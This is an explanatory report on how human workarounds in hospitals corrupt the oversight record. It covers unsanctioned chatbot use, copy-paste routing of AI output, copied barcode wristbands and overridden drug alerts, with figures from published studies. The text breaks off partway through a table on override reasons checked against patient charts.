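# How user workarounds corrupt the oversight record of deployed AI systems

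## What the oversight record is and how a workaround changes it

The oversight record of a deployed AI system consists of the audit logs, incident reports and evaluation data from which others judge how people use the system and how safe it is. In health care, these systems include chat assistants and ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Managers, regulators and developers are rarely in the room when a clinician uses one, so they depend on the record. A workaround is a way of getting work done that departs from a system's rules or intended use, usually because the intended way is slow or blocked. Workarounds can change the record unintentionally. For example, when a nurse signs for a drug before giving it, or a doctor types a patient's history into a chatbot on a private phone, the work gets done, often well, but the record no longer matches what happened.

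### The three parts of the record

An audit log is an automatic record of who did what in a computer system, and when. A hospital's main audit log belongs to the electronic health record, the software clinicians use to read and write a patient's notes, orders and results. US privacy law requires hospitals to record and examine activity in any system that holds electronic patient data, as the US Department of Health and Human Services explains in *Understanding the Importance of Audit Controls* (2017). Entries typically cover log-on attempts, the device used, and the files a user opened, edited or deleted. The law lets each hospital decide what to log and how often to review it.

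Security staff use these logs to trace improper access. In malpractice cases, lawyers can use a log to establish whether a clinician saw an important note at once or hours later, according to the *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia*. Researchers increasingly use the logs too. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) found 102 studies from two and a half years that measured clinicians' work from audit logs and similar files. Only eight reported validating their measures. Validation matters because a log records events, and researchers have to infer activities from them. If three minutes pass between two clicks, the clinician may have been reading a note or may have walked away. Work outside the system leaves no events to interpret. For that reason, *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit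 Logs*, a 2019 study of what doctors did after opening an alert, may have missed some of their responses.

An incident report is an account, usually by staff, of something that harmed a patient or could have. Hospitals use these reports to find and fix causes, and pass some on to regulators and manufacturers. The reports have large gaps even without AI. For HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the health department's inspector general checked whether hospitals had captured harm events already found in a review of patients on Medicare, the US public insurance for older and disabled people. The review found 299 harm events among 770 patients, survey answers covered 266 of them, and 49% were absent from the hospitals' reporting and surveillance systems, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). Staff often did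 not consider the event to be harm, or said that capturing it was not standard practice.

Even when hospitals capture an event, they may not report it to regulators. A companion memorandum, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, found that 15 of 94 captured events met the rules for outside reporting, and hospitals had reported five. Fifteen is a small sample, but the result is consistent with that of the larger one.

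For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected reports of harm and malfunction in a public database called MAUDE. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* rules out using the reports to calculate or compare rates of harm. People under-report, some reports are inaccurate, and often nobody has verified that the device caused the event. The database also has no information on how often people use the device, which is the denominator needed to calculate a rate. The National Academies' *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) found the same problem in most of the surveillance programmes it examined, which had no reliable count of the devices in clinical use. In March 2026 the FDA announced that a unified system, AEMS, would replace MAUDE that May, but merging databases does not by itself supply a count of uses.

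A post-deployment evaluation is a study or routine check of how a tool performs in real use. Hospitals need these checks because performance can drift when the data, the vendor's software or the staff's way of working changes. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance that asks hospitals to do the checks themselves. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*, the guidance also asks hospitals to decide who is responsible for monitoring each tool and to report AI safety events voluntarily to independent organisations. *New Joint Commission Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a summary by the law firm Katten, lists regular validation and an AI dashboard among the expected measures. Such a dashboard would normally take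 its data on use from logs and its data on harm from incident reports, so an error in either source would also affect the evaluation.

### Workarounds, shadow AI and copy-paste routing

Research on workarounds is much older than chatbots, and for a long time it had no settled definition of the term. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 58 studies and found that fewer than 30% defined it. The review defines a workaround as behaviour that may differ from what the organisation prescribes or intends, and that gets around or temporarily fixes an evident or perceived obstacle. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) likewise counts actions that depart from implicit rules or from what the designers had in mind. Both definitions include departures from what was intended, so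 a person can work around a system without breaking any written rule.

Shadow AI means AI tools that people use for work without the organisation's approval. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang et al., 2026) defines it more narrowly for medicine, as tools that have not passed the assessment European law requires of medical devices and that the employer has not bought, endorsed or overseen. The paper analyses written answers from 357 Swedish doctors, collected in the winter of 2023–24. The doctors mostly described using ChatGPT, through personal accounts and on private devices. The survey included only doctors who already used AI, so it provides evidence of what they used it for, but not of how common the practice is.

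Outside medicine, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed leaders at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations for *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026). Only one organisation reported no shadow AI, and it had blocked unapproved tools early. Hospitals had similar workarounds earlier. In *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility* (2026), Rader and Brownstein recall that clinicians photographed wounds on their own phones and sent the pictures through messaging apps before secure image-sharing existed.

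Copy-paste routing is moving information by hand into an AI tool and its output back into the official system, so that neither system logs the whole path. One of the Swedish doctors entered information from complex radiology reports into ChatGPT and got back a letter that patients could understand more easily. Suppose the doctor then pastes such a letter into the health record. The hospital's log would show the doctor opening a radiology report and, minutes later, saving a letter. The chatbot account would contain a block of text and a reply, perhaps with nothing to connect them to a patient's chart, and the hospital has no access to a private account. The hospital's record has therefore lost the letter's provenance, which is its traceable origin, including whether an AI wrote it. If the letter misstates a finding, whoever investigates will start from a log that lists the doctor as its author.

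### Unsanctioned use and untraceable use

Whether a use is allowed is separate from whether it leaves a trace, so the record could have gaps even if everyone followed the rules.

Forbidden use can leave plenty of traces. One of the Australian organisations reported more than 1,300 events in a month from software that flags sensitive data leaving the network, and another could tell from its logs that staff were uploading documents to ChatGPT in large numbers. Such traces establish that somebody used a tool, but often not what they used it for.

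Permitted use of an AI system can leave no oversight record. Many of the organisations that Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues studied allowed public AI services on work devices and trusted employees' judgement, and several had no formal monitoring of those services. Vendors also switched on AI features inside software that the organisation had approved long before. One interviewee described staff using "approved technology with data they have approved access to" in ways that nobody had assessed. *I know I shouldn't but …* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2025), a study of nurses giving medicines in two Australian hospitals, provides an older example without AI. Certain drugs require a check by a second nurse. At one hospital, the second nurse had to enter a username and password before the system would record an injection as given. At the other, the nurse giving the drug typed the colleague's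 name into a comment box. Both procedures were official, but the comment box is much weaker evidence that a second nurse did the check.

So approving a tool repairs the record only if its use is also logged. Banning a tool may make the record worse. Several of the Australian interviewees expected a ban to push people onto personal devices, where, one said, "we can't see it at all".

### Four ways a record goes wrong

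Sometimes a workaround leaves no entry in the record. For example, if a doctor asks ChatGPT about a rare condition and acts on the answer, the hospital's systems have no record of the exchange. If the advice causes harm and nobody files an incident report, the harm goes unrecorded too.

An entry can also be false. On the wards that Debono and colleagues observed for the 2025 study, nurses sometimes signed off a medicine before giving it. When a dose was more than an hour late, some marked it as "delayed", which removed the overdue alert from the screen. At one of the hospitals, the alert appeared next to the patient's name. Colleagues could easily work out whose patient it was, and nurses took the alert as a sign of personal failure. False entries are harder to find than missing ones because the log looks complete. The log also looks complete when a nurse scans a spare barcode instead of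 the one on the patient's wrist.

Other entries describe a real event but name the wrong person or tool. On the same wards, the nurse the system listed as the checker had sometimes given the drug. With AI, the mistake can be about which software was used. If a hospital has approved one chat assistant and a doctor's AI-written letter turns out to be wrong, people will probably blame that assistant, even if the text came from a private account.

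The hardest error to spot is an unrepresentative sample, which can occur even when every recorded case is accurate. The Swedish doctors said they turned to ChatGPT for rare conditions and for symptoms that were difficult to interpret. If staff take their hard questions to a private tool and leave the routine ones to the approved tool, the approved tool's log fills up with easy cases, and its error rate looks lower than it would if staff used the tool for all their questions. This is an inference from the doctors' accounts, as Petersson and colleagues did not count cases. Selection in logs is well documented, though. Among the studies that Rule and colleagues reviewed, those relying on software vendors' ready-made measures covered only physicians and advanced practice providers such as nurse practitioners, and 83% of them looked only at outpatient care. A hospital would therefore have no sound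 basis for generalising from those measures to its ward nurses.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a hospital has approved one AI tool, and its logs show 10,000 uses in a year, which led to 20 harms. Staff also used another tool 5,000 times without logging it, and those uses led to 30 harms. Altogether that is 50 harms in 15,000 uses, or 0.33%. The rate the hospital calculates depends on which of these numbers it has.

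| What reaches the record | Harms | Uses | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 50 | 15,000 | 0.33% |
| The approved tool's harms and uses only | 20 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| All harms, blamed on the approved tool, and only its uses | 50 | 10,000 | 0.5% |
| The approved tool's harms, but all uses | 20 | 15,000 | 0.13% |

If the harms from unlogged uses also go unrecorded, AI at this hospital looks safer than it is. It looks more dangerous than it is if staff report those harms and the hospital blames them on the only tool it knows about. Nobody can tell the direction of the error from the recorded rate alone, because it depends on which part of the record is missing.

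The last row shows that correcting only the denominator can make the estimate worse. If the hospital learns about the 5,000 extra uses, say from network data, but still has no reports of the harms, its estimate falls from 0.2% to 0.13%, further from the true rate of 0.33%. Errors can also cancel. If the hospital wrongly attributes a share *f* of the 30 unlogged harms to the approved tool, the recorded rate is (20 + 30*f*) / 10,000. When *f* is about 0.44, this matches the true rate by coincidence.

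The right figure also depends on the question. For the approved tool alone, 0.2% is correct, and the 0.5% figure could lead the hospital to withdraw the safer of its two tools. The other tool's rate is 30 in 5,000, or 0.6%, though the comparison holds only if staff used both tools for similar cases. If the unlogged uses had led to 5 harms instead of 30, the true overall rate would be 0.17%, and a record missing all of those uses and their harms would overstate the danger.

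### Why people work around systems

"Corrupt" here describes the data, as in a corrupt file, not the people who use workarounds. Koppel and colleagues found none of the workarounds they identified to be malicious and traced many to faults in the system's design. The Australian interviewees said much the same about shadow AI, and the Swedish doctors mostly wanted a second opinion, a clearer letter or less paperwork. Well-intentioned workarounds can still be unsafe. The 2013 review by Debono and colleagues concluded that workarounds can both undermine and improve patient safety, and nurses in the 2025 study worried about the risks of their own workarounds.

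They also worried about punishment. Many lowered their voices when the subject came up, and some expected no support from the hospital if they departed from policy and something went wrong. This makes the record harder to correct, because the people who know where it is wrong have a reason to keep quiet.

Some workarounds protect patients. Hospital policy required nurses to bring the computer trolley to the bedside, but a trolley brought to an infectious patient could carry drug-resistant bacteria to the next room. Some nurses therefore printed the medication record, took the paper into the isolation room, threw it away there and signed for the drugs after leaving. This lowered the risk of spreading infection but added some risk of a medication error. It also made the signing time in the log later than the time the patient got the drug.

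## Barcode scanning: what nurses did and what the log showed

In barcode medication administration, a nurse scans a code on the patient's wristband and another on the drug, and software compares both with the prescription before the patient takes anything. The system involves no AI, but it is a useful starting point because researchers have spent years observing nurses in person as they scan, so there are independent accounts of what the nurses did as well as the software's record.

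Hospitals wanted barcode scanning because staff rarely catch mistakes made while giving a drug. Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Medication Errors Occurring with the Use of Bar-Code Administration Technology* (2008) cites a study in which staff intercepted close to half of prescribing errors but only 2% of errors in giving the drug.

### How scanning works and what it logs

In the systems that Koppel and colleagues studied, a dose should go like this:

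1. The nurse scans a staff badge to open the system.
2. The nurse collects the drugs from where the ward keeps them.
3. The nurse compares the labels with the electronic medication record, which lists what the patient is due.
4. The nurse scans the barcode on each drug.
5. The nurse scans the patient's wristband.
6. The patient gets the drug.
7. The nurse charts it, which means recording it as given.

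If the drug, dose, time or patient does not match the prescription, the software sounds an alarm or shows a warning. The nurse can then fix the mistake or enter an override, which is a logged decision to proceed despite a warning or without a required check. The nurse must pick a reason for the override from a list or type one. Nurses also use overrides when a barcode is missing or will not scan. A central database stores every alert, override and administration.

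The software cannot detect whether the nurse read the label or the patient swallowed the tablet. An entry for a dose given shows only that someone charted the dose. Similarly, the badge scan identifies a badge, which may not belong to the person holding the scanner.

### Fifteen workarounds, three of them found in the log

From 2003 to 2006, Koppel and colleagues studied a 470-bed teaching hospital in the American Midwest and four East Coast hospitals with a combined 929 beds. They used five methods because they expected each to miss something. They watched drug rounds, making 62 structured observations and shadowing 31 nurses. They interviewed nurses, pharmacists and hospital leaders, and sat in on staff meetings about the scanners. At the Midwest hospital, they joined an exercise in which staff listed every way that giving a drug could go wrong. The staff came up with 202, of which 92 involved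 the barcode system. The researchers also analysed the four East Coast hospitals' override log for December 2005.

They found 15 types of workaround. In seven, the nurse or doctor skipped a step. In one, the nurse did the steps in the wrong order, and the other seven involved changing or adding a step. The table gives some examples. The second column is inferred from how the systems work, and the third shows whether the paper lists the log as a source for that workaround.

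| Workaround | What the log would contain | Log listed as a source? |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a drug without scanning the wristband | An override and a reason | Yes |
| Giving a drug without scanning its barcode | An override and a reason | Yes |
| Giving part of a dose and charting all of it | A full dose | Yes |
| Scanning a copy of the wristband | A successful wristband scan | No |
| Scanning one packet several times instead of scanning each packet | Several successful drug scans | No |
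| Confirming a colleague's high-risk drug without looking at it | A completed double check, where the hospital logs one | No |
| Charting a drug before the patient takes it | A dose given, possibly one the patient never took | No |

The paper lists the log as a source for only the first three of the 15 rows, a count taken from its table rather than a statistic it reports. For the other 12, the researchers relied on watching, interviews, meetings and the failure exercise. This makes sense because the log shows when a nurse skips a scan and enters an override, but not when a nurse scans one packet four times instead of scanning four packets. If one of the four packets holds a different strength, the log will still show four correct tablets.

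### What the reasons in the log were worth

The December log covered 307,698 administrations. The researchers could assign a cause to 31,772 overrides, or 10.3% of administrations. They excluded another 1,376 overrides because the reason was ambiguous or the nurse was charting after the event. The reported override rate for patient identification was 4.2%.

The recorded reasons were much less informative than these totals suggest. Koppel and colleagues classified 24,620 of the 31,772 medication overrides as unspecified failures to scan. In these cases, the nurse had reported that the barcode would not scan, but not whether the fault lay with the barcode, the scanner or something else. Another 5,062 overrides involved a missing or unreadable barcode. The categories overlap a little, so some overrides are counted twice. Only 35 overrides were classified under scanning being slower or harder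 than the alternative, a category that includes emergencies, and three under seeing no need to scan. They classified none under inadequate staffing, though it came up in both the interviews and the failure exercise.

The authors warn that the override data are the staff's explanations and do not directly measure how often any workaround or cause occurred. "Would not scan" is also easy to enter, and nobody can check it afterwards. A hospital that took these numbers literally would conclude that it had a barcode problem and no staffing problem.

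A later study at a London hospital group supports that suspicion. *Barcode medication administration system use and safety implications* covers 613,868 administrations on five wards over the 16 months after the system arrived. Nurses who skipped a scan had to choose a reason from a menu. On four of the wards, the most common choice was the first option, that the barcode was unreadable, which made up 44% to 75% of the reasons given. Researchers observing nurses elsewhere in the hospital group saw some of them click past the prompt without trying to scan.

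The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US organisation that collects reports of drug errors, heard the same complaint in a survey of hospitals it launched in March 2026. According to *Survey Shows Room for Improvement with Three New Best Practices for Hospitals*, nurses often select the first reason offered, which was a broken scanner, so genuine barcode faults are hard to identify and go unreported. The record therefore makes the scanners look less reliable than they are and hides the labels that need replacing.

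### The copied wristband

Koppel and colleagues found copies of patients' wristband barcodes on door frames, clipboards, supply cupboards and the scanners themselves. Some nurses carried copies on a belt ring or wore them around their sleeves. The researchers did not count how often nurses used the copies.

Suppose a nurse has six patients and a computer cart that does not fit through the doors to their rooms. Someone has printed spare wristbands. In the corridor, the nurse scans a drug for the patient in bed 4, then the spare wristband for bed 4. The drug, dose and time match what that patient is due, so the software shows no alert. The nurse charts the dose, then goes in and gives it.

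The database now contains a successful drug scan, a successful wristband scan and a dose given, just as it would after a scan at the bedside. The software has confirmed that the patient in bed 4 should get the drug. But the wristband scan was supposed to establish who was in the bed, and scanning a copy establishes only which patient the nurse had in mind. If the nurse goes to bed 5 by mistake, the log still shows that the patient in bed 4 got the drug, and it has no entry for the dose given to the patient in bed 5.

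Now suppose a colleague's patient has chewed through the wristband. The colleague asks for the patient's name and date of birth, compares them with the chart, and enters an override. A report on scanning rates would count the colleague as a failure and the first nurse as a success, even though only the colleague checked the patient's identity.

Copied wristbands therefore make the system look safer than it is, and reviewers can rarely detect them from the log alone. Timestamps might show that a nurse scanned six patients' wristbands within a minute, but they would not help reviewers detect a single copy taped to the right patient's door.

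### Clean scans and wrong drugs

Nurses can also scan a substitute for the drug's own barcode, which ISMP calls proxy scanning. ISMP's *Implement Strategies to Prevent Persistent Medication Errors and Hazards* (2024) describes a fatal case. A patient with rectal bleeding was due for a colonoscopy and needed Suprep, a drink that clears the bowel. The nurse instead picked up NaturaLyte, an acid concentrate that staff dilute for use in dialysis machines. It would not scan after several attempts, so the nurse called the pharmacy, and a pharmacist sent up a label with the barcode for Suprep. The nurse scanned the patient's armband and the label, then gave the patient the concentrate. The patient died the next morning.

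Patient Safety Solutions' *Practices Lead to Fatal Medication Error* (2023) adds that the ward was short-staffed and the nurse had more patients than usual. The nurse may have mistaken NaturaLyte for a version of GoLYTELY, a more familiar bowel preparation. The patient could not finish the drink, so a nurse on the next shift gave the rest through a feeding tube. ISMP's original account did not give a cause of death.

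Before the label arrived, the scanner had correctly rejected the container because it did not hold a medicine. With the label on, the container scanned successfully as Suprep. Anyone who later checked only the scans would have found the right drug and the right patient. The nurse had stopped and asked the pharmacy for help, as most hospitals would want.

A barcode can match when the drug is wrong, even if the nurse follows the rules. A Pennsylvania hospital reported an incident in which the pharmacy confused two similar names and entered lamivudine, an HIV drug, instead of lamotrigine, which treats epilepsy. A nurse verified the order as correct, so the barcode matched. A doctor noticed the error when reading the patient's medication list. ECRI's *MERP Annual Review Exposes How Manufacturer Labeling/Quality Issues Impact Medication Safety* describes a case in which a pharmacy technician put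 an antibiotic's label on a bag of insulin. The nurse scanned that label rather than the manufacturer's barcode on the bag. Staff found the patient unresponsive, but the patient recovered.

Missing entries have caused harm more directly, because other nurses act on the record during the same shift. In one of the Pennsylvania reports, a nurse gave a blood pressure drug without scanning or charting it, and a second nurse saw the dose still listed as due and gave it again. In another, a nurse gave a patient's bedtime drugs but ran to an emergency before recording them, and a colleague trying to help gave them a second time.

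### Workarounds, errors and workload

Koppel and colleagues listed the types of error that each workaround might allow, but did not measure errors or harm. *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018) reports a Dutch study in which observers recorded 5,793 administrations to 1,230 patients. When a nurse used a workaround, the odds of a medication error were about three times as high (adjusted odds ratio 3.06, 95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78).

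It is less clear that the workarounds caused the errors. Omitted doses made up 78% of the errors, drugs that nobody had ordered 8%, and wrong doses 6%. Scanning is mainly meant to stop wrong drugs, wrong doses and wrong patients, and it is not obvious how skipping a scan would lead a nurse to miss a dose. A nurse with too many patients might both skip scans and miss doses.

A second analysis of the same data, *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020), gives some reason to take that explanation seriously. It examined when the 272 nurses in the study were most likely to use workarounds. The four hospitals had used barcode scanning for at least two years. The nurses knew an observer was with them, but not exactly what the observer was recording. The observers, who were pharmacy students, compared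 their notes with local procedures after each round.

Observers saw at least one workaround in 3,633 administrations, or 62.7%, though the 2018 paper's conclusion gives 66%. In 36% of these cases, the nurse did not scan at all. In another 28%, the workaround involved identifying the patient, for instance because the patient had no wristband. In 11%, it involved the drug scan, including scanning drugs for several patients at once.

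Workload had the strongest association with workarounds. The odds of a workaround were 5.61 times as high when nurses had six or more patients each as when they had five or fewer, although the confidence interval is wide (2.90 to 10.83). The odds were 3.6 times as high on the evening round as on the early morning one, and somewhat higher for non-oral drugs and for drug types the wards rarely used. The nurse's experience made no significant difference, which counts against the idea that workarounds are a habit of beginners or only a result of poor training.

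The most important factor the Dutch observers found, understaffing, does not appear in Koppel's override log. The studies covered different hospitals in different decades, and the log may not have offered understaffing as a reason. Still, a nurse who is behind on a round has little reason to type that into a system that managers read, and "barcode will not scan" is quicker to enter.

Subtracting the 10.3% override rate in Koppel's log from the Dutch 62.7% would not show how much the log missed, because the hospitals, years and definitions all differ. But some of the gap is expected. For example, an observer would count scanning several patients' drugs together as a workaround, but doing so need not produce an override.

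Mulac, Mathiesen and colleagues (2021), in *Barcode medication administration technology use in hospital practice*, observed 44 nurses giving 884 medications to 213 patients on two wards of a 700-bed hospital in Norway. The nurses scanned 71% of the medications and 80% of the wristbands. The system did not make override logs or scanning statistics available to compare with these observations, so without observers the hospital had no straightforward way of knowing how often nurses scanned. Both percentages are probably too high for an ordinary day, since several nurses said they did not use the scanner daily, and some said they were using it because someone was watching.

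### Why nurses work around the scanner

Koppel and colleagues counted 31 probable causes of the workarounds. Of these, 11 involved the technology, three the task, 12 the organisation, two the patient and three the surroundings. Many were mundane. Wristbands got wet or torn, and some drug barcodes were unreadable because they were covered by labels reminding staff to scan them. Batteries ran out, and staff who had learned not to trust them left them charging all the time, which made them fail sooner. One hospital system eventually replaced every battery.

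Other causes put the rules in conflict with good care. Scanning a sleeping patient may mean waking them. In an emergency, a nurse may reasonably give the drug before scanning. In an isolation room, the plastic cover that keeps a scanner clean may also stop it from working. The pharmacy might send a 10 mg syringe of morphine for a 4 mg order. The nurse scans the syringe, the system charts 10 mg, and correcting the amount takes extra steps. If the nurse skips those steps, the record shows two and a half times the dose the patient received.

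Most workarounds had several causes, and most causes led to several workarounds. The paper links 19 of the 31 causes to one workaround, not scanning the drug, and links one cause, slow or difficult scanning, to 14 of the 15 workarounds. So a hospital could fix its scanner batteries and still have nurses skipping scans. The authors doubted that repeating the rules or adding more would help much, and argued that following the policy should nearly always be easier than working around it.

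The Norwegian nurses had similar problems more than a decade later. Their scanners were attached by cable to laptops on bulky carts, so nurses sometimes scanned the drugs in the corridor and left the cart there, where the scanner could not reach the patient's wristband. The medication room was far from most patients. Laptop batteries were low in 28 of the observations. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of interview and observation studies, also lists missing or unusable barcodes, unavailable devices, poor network connections and distractions.

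### What scanning catches

Scanning still prevents errors. Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026) cites a study at one academic medical centre where errors other than wrong timing fell by 41.1% after the hospital introduced barcodes with an electronic medication record, and errors that could have harmed a patient fell by 50.8%. In a Norwegian hospital where nurses left more than a quarter of drugs unscanned, scanning stopped them from giving the wrong medication to 11 of the 213 patients.

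Koppel and colleagues also report evidence that scanning helped. In unpublished data from the four East Coast hospitals, 23,828 alerts between June 2006 and May 2007 apparently led staff to change what they were doing, for example by switching to the right drug or patient. That is nearly four for every 1,000 times that staff gave a drug or identified a patient. Nurses at these hospitals overrode about one medication in ten, but the benefit was large enough that abandoning the scanners because of the workarounds would have done more harm than good.

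The researchers inferred that a mistake had been corrected when the log showed an alert with no override after it. The London study shows why such counts need care. If a doctor prescribes 5 mg and the nurse scans two 2.5 mg tablets, the system may warn of a wrong medication although the dose is correct. Counting that alert as a caught error exaggerates the benefit of scanning. The data can also overstate the number of potential errors. If a nurse cannot scan a worn wristband and confirms the patient's identity some other way, the log records an overridden alert, which the study's method classes as a potential error.

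The London researchers examined 586 alerts from four wards in September 2020 and found that 216, or 37%, changed what the nurse did. Alerts for the wrong patient's wristband did so in 93 of 114 cases, compared with 31 of 117 for alerts about an expired or discontinued order. A copied wristband can disable the wrong-patient alerts, because a nurse who scans the correct copy and then walks to the wrong bed gets no warning. If the London pattern holds elsewhere, the workaround that is hardest to detect in the log also removes one of the system's most useful checks.

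### When the scanning rate becomes a target

Leapfrog, a US organisation that grades hospitals for employers and other buyers of health care, includes the scanning rate in its standard. To meet it, a hospital must have a barcode system in all the relevant units, and staff must scan both the patient and the drug in 95% of bedside administrations. For comparison, in June 2004 staff at 85 hospitals of one large American chain scanned 64% of armbands and 86% of drug labels, according to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory.

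Many more hospitals have since met the standard. Leapfrog Group's earlier report, *Bar Code Medication Administration*, found that only a third of hospitals fully met it. Those that fell short had most often missed the 95% rate or lacked some of the required warnings. Becker's Hospital Review's *What’s driving hospitals’ medication safety advances?* reports that 47% met the standard in 2018 and roughly 88% more recently.

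Much of this improvement may be real. Hospitals can raise the rate by buying wireless scanners, testing barcodes before drugs reach the ward and replacing damaged wristbands. But scanning a copied wristband or a spare drug label also raises the rate, while openly overriding the scan lowers it. A nurse under pressure to reach 95% has a reason to switch from a workaround that shows in the log to one that doesn't. If many nurses did so, the rate would rise while patients became less protected. None of the studies described here compared the use of copied barcodes before and after a hospital adopted a target, so how often this happens is unknown.

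The pressure is greatest where nurses cannot meet the target honestly. On the Norwegian wards, only 688 of the 884 medications had a barcode, so a nurse who scanned every one of them would have reached 78%. The nurses scanned 91% of the medications they could scan, but only 71% of the total. A target based on all administrations would have counted the pharmacy's missing labels against them.

Scanning fell on four of the five London wards, and on the busiest it had dropped to about 5% of drugs by July 2020. On the fifth, a senior nurse ran a campaign with the slogan "we scan because we can" and recognised the staff who scanned most. Drug scanning there rose from under 20% to over 55%, and wristband scanning from 30% to 75%. The senior nurses also talked to staff about what was getting in the way of scanning and tried to fix it, so most of the increase was probably genuine. But the evidence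 for the increase comes from the scanning log, and the researchers did their bedside observations in other areas, so those observations can't confirm it.

Leapfrog's standard also requires hospitals to adopt at least six of eight practices for preventing workarounds. ISMP's 2026 survey suggests that hospitals are further along in reviewing scanning data than in preventing them. Of the 93 respondents, 76% said their hospital had fully implemented regular reviews of scanning rates and similar data, but only 53% said the same of steps to prevent proxy scanning. Some respondents cited barcode images that nurses could find online as a barrier. Others said that scans made after the patient had taken the drug were hard to detect, and that compliance reports lacked the detail to show what was really happening on the ward.

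Someone has to observe nurses to find that out. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better?* describes the first time someone at its author's hospital watched a nurse use the new barcode system. The label on the drug was smudged, so the nurse copied a label from the prescribing software and used that instead. The article recommends regular observation, provided that staff know nobody will punish them for what the observer sees. It also suggests that the observer ask afterwards, "Would you have done it that way if I were not observing?"

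## Overridden alerts: what a click and a stated reason are worth

When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software may warn that the dose is too high or that the drug could interact with another. The doctor accepts the warning or overrides it, often choosing a reason from a menu, as nurses do when a barcode will not scan. Most of these alerts follow fixed rules and involve no AI, but hospitals now judge AI tools by similar clicks. Researchers have compared prescribers' clicks with patients' charts for over twenty years.

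### From the order to the click

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes a fairly typical system in 36 primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks it against the patient's current medicines, using about 5,000 rules on drug interactions. If the interaction could be fatal, the doctor has to stop one of the drugs to proceed. If it is likely to cause serious injury, the doctor can cancel the order or override the alert. To override it, the doctor must give a reason: they will monitor the patient, will adjust the dose, know that the patient has tolerated the combination, have no reasonable alternative, or have some "other" reason. For milder interactions, the software shows a note that the doctor can ignore.

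The log therefore records the alert, the choice and the reason, but not what led to the choice. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers. Its flow chart covers whether the doctor read the alert, understood it, weighed the risks against the benefits and then selected the intended option. A doctor may override an alert after doing all of this or none of it. In one survey in the review, 22% of British general practitioners admitted overriding interaction alerts without checking them. Accepting an alert can also be a mistake if the patient needed the drug.

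### How often doctors override alerts, and how often they are right

In the studies that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed, doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of most kinds of alert. Rates have stayed high since. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2023 study of one hospital, found that doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts.

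Karen Nanji and colleagues ran two of the largest studies that also examined whether overrides were justified. In the first, which covered outpatients, prescribers overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts, or 53%, according to HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts*. Reviewers judged 53% of the overrides appropriate, but the National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* reports that this share ranged from 12% for alerts about kidney function to 92% for allergy alerts. In the second study, at a 793-bed teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 73% of alerts, and about 60% of the overrides were appropriate. For kidney alerts, only 2.2% of overrides were appropriate, as Becker's Hospital Review's *73 of medication related ehr alerts are overridden* reports. A hospital's total override rate would not show that it should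 probably switch off some allergy alerts and worry about overrides of kidney alerts.

The arithmetic explains why the total reveals so little. Let *p* be the share of alerts that are relevant to the patient, *a* the share of irrelevant alerts that doctors override, and *b* the share of relevant alerts that they override. Then:

override rate = (1 − *p*) × *a* + *p* × *b*

Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 alerts. At the first, 100 are relevant, and the doctors accept those and override the other 900. At the second, 500 are relevant, but the doctors are tired of alerts and override 90% of them, relevant or not. Both hospitals have an override rate of 90%, but doctors at the first dismissed no relevant alerts, while doctors at the second dismissed 450.

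In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022), reviewers examined the charts behind 382 alerts in the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul and found only 28 of the alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant. They judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate, but most of these responses were overrides of irrelevant alerts. Doctors overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts.

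Twenty-eight is a small number, and the researchers had chosen alerts that doctors often overrode. The reviewers also disagreed fairly often about whether a doctor's response was appropriate. Their kappa was 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So expert review is better evidence than the click, but it is sometimes a matter of opinion too.

### Checking the stated reason against the chart

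A stated reason ought to help distinguish overrides caused by a bad alert from those caused by a tired doctor. Slight and colleagues tested this by checking whether doctors had done what they said. They took eight overrides from each of the 62 doctors with the highest override rates, 496 in all. They set aside 158 as inappropriate because the drug combination was too risky. A pharmacist read the charts for the other 338.

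Suppose a doctor prescribes a common antibiotic, trimethoprim/sulfamethoxazole, to a patient on the blood thinner warfarin. The software warns of an interaction, and the doctor selects "will monitor as recommended". For warfarin, the researchers counted this as true if the doctor ordered a clotting test within three weeks. The results for the main reasons were:

| Reason in the log | Overrides checked | Supported by the chart |
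|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | 43 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | 21 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | 63 (81%) |
| "Other", with no explanation | 80 | 70 (88%) |

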